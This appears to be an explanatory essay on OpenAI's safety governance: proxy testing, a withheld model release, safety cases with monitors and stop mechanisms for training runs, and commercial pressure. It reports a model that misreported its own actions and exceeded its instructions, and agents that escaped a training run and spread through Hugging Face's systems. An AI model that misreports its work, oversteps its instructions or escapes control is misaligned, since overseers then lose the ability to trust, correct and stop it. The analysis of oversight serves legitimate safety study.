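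The evidence for alignment is also indirect. Nobody can test a model in every situation, so OpenAI relies on proxies such as fixed tests and observations of real use. In one of its studies, models that often reason about how a test works respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in use. A developer can therefore use test scores to compare two models with some confidence, but can't tell from the scores how often either one will misbehave.

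Test results sometimes block a release. In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the decision and thought it sensible to skip a version when the previous one was less than a month old. He also noted that Altman treated the decision as normal business because users would not have liked the model. An equally risky model that customers loved would be a harder test of whether test results can block a release.

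### Safety cases for an unfinished system

In a safety case, a developer must explain why the layers it has are enough for the work it wants to do now. If the system is unfinished, the developer should state which layers are missing, what limits take their place, and what would make the argument fail.

If only people can stop a training run, its safety case might claim that staff can always end the run before an escaped agent does serious damage. Staff needed two and a half hours in September, and the agents took 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems in July, so the claim holds with a margin of about ten hours. If the next model works six times as fast, it would need only about two hours to spread, and the same procedures would be too slow. The developer would then know before starting the run that it has to build a faster way to stop it or keep the run smaller.

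OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in September. The Indian Express reports that they call for a live monitor with high recall and a way to page a person and pause the run. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The extra vetoes add less if every reviewer relies on the same document, written by the team that wants to start the run.

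OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines are early ones, and they cover reinforcement learning but not internal use or public release, the stages where a model has left the sandbox.

### Commercial pressure

All of these strategies assume that the developer will wait for the remaining layers before widening access. But it may widen access as soon as the first good layer is ready, intending to add the next one soon. Suppose it has the good stop mechanism and the poor monitor, and doubles its use of the system. Harm rises from 82 units to 164. When the better monitor arrives, harm falls to 119, which is still more than the 100 units the system would have caused at its original scale with no oversight.

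In California's lawsuit, the state's attorney general makes the broader accusation, quoted by ITPro, that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has tested that claim yet. The pauses are evidence against its simplest version, since they delayed research and cost the company money. But the longest pauses came after escapes. They show that OpenAI will stop after a visible failure, which is easier to justify to colleagues and investors than waiting for a layer whose absence has not yet hurt anyone.

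Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it asked for industry-wide standards. Under its proposal, developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model. One suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

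If rivals accepted a common threshold, a cautious company would lose less by waiting. The threshold would also settle part of the order in advance, because monitoring would have to be good enough before the model became more capable. But a threshold based only on monitoring would have let the September run go ahead, because that run's weakness was in the stopping step.
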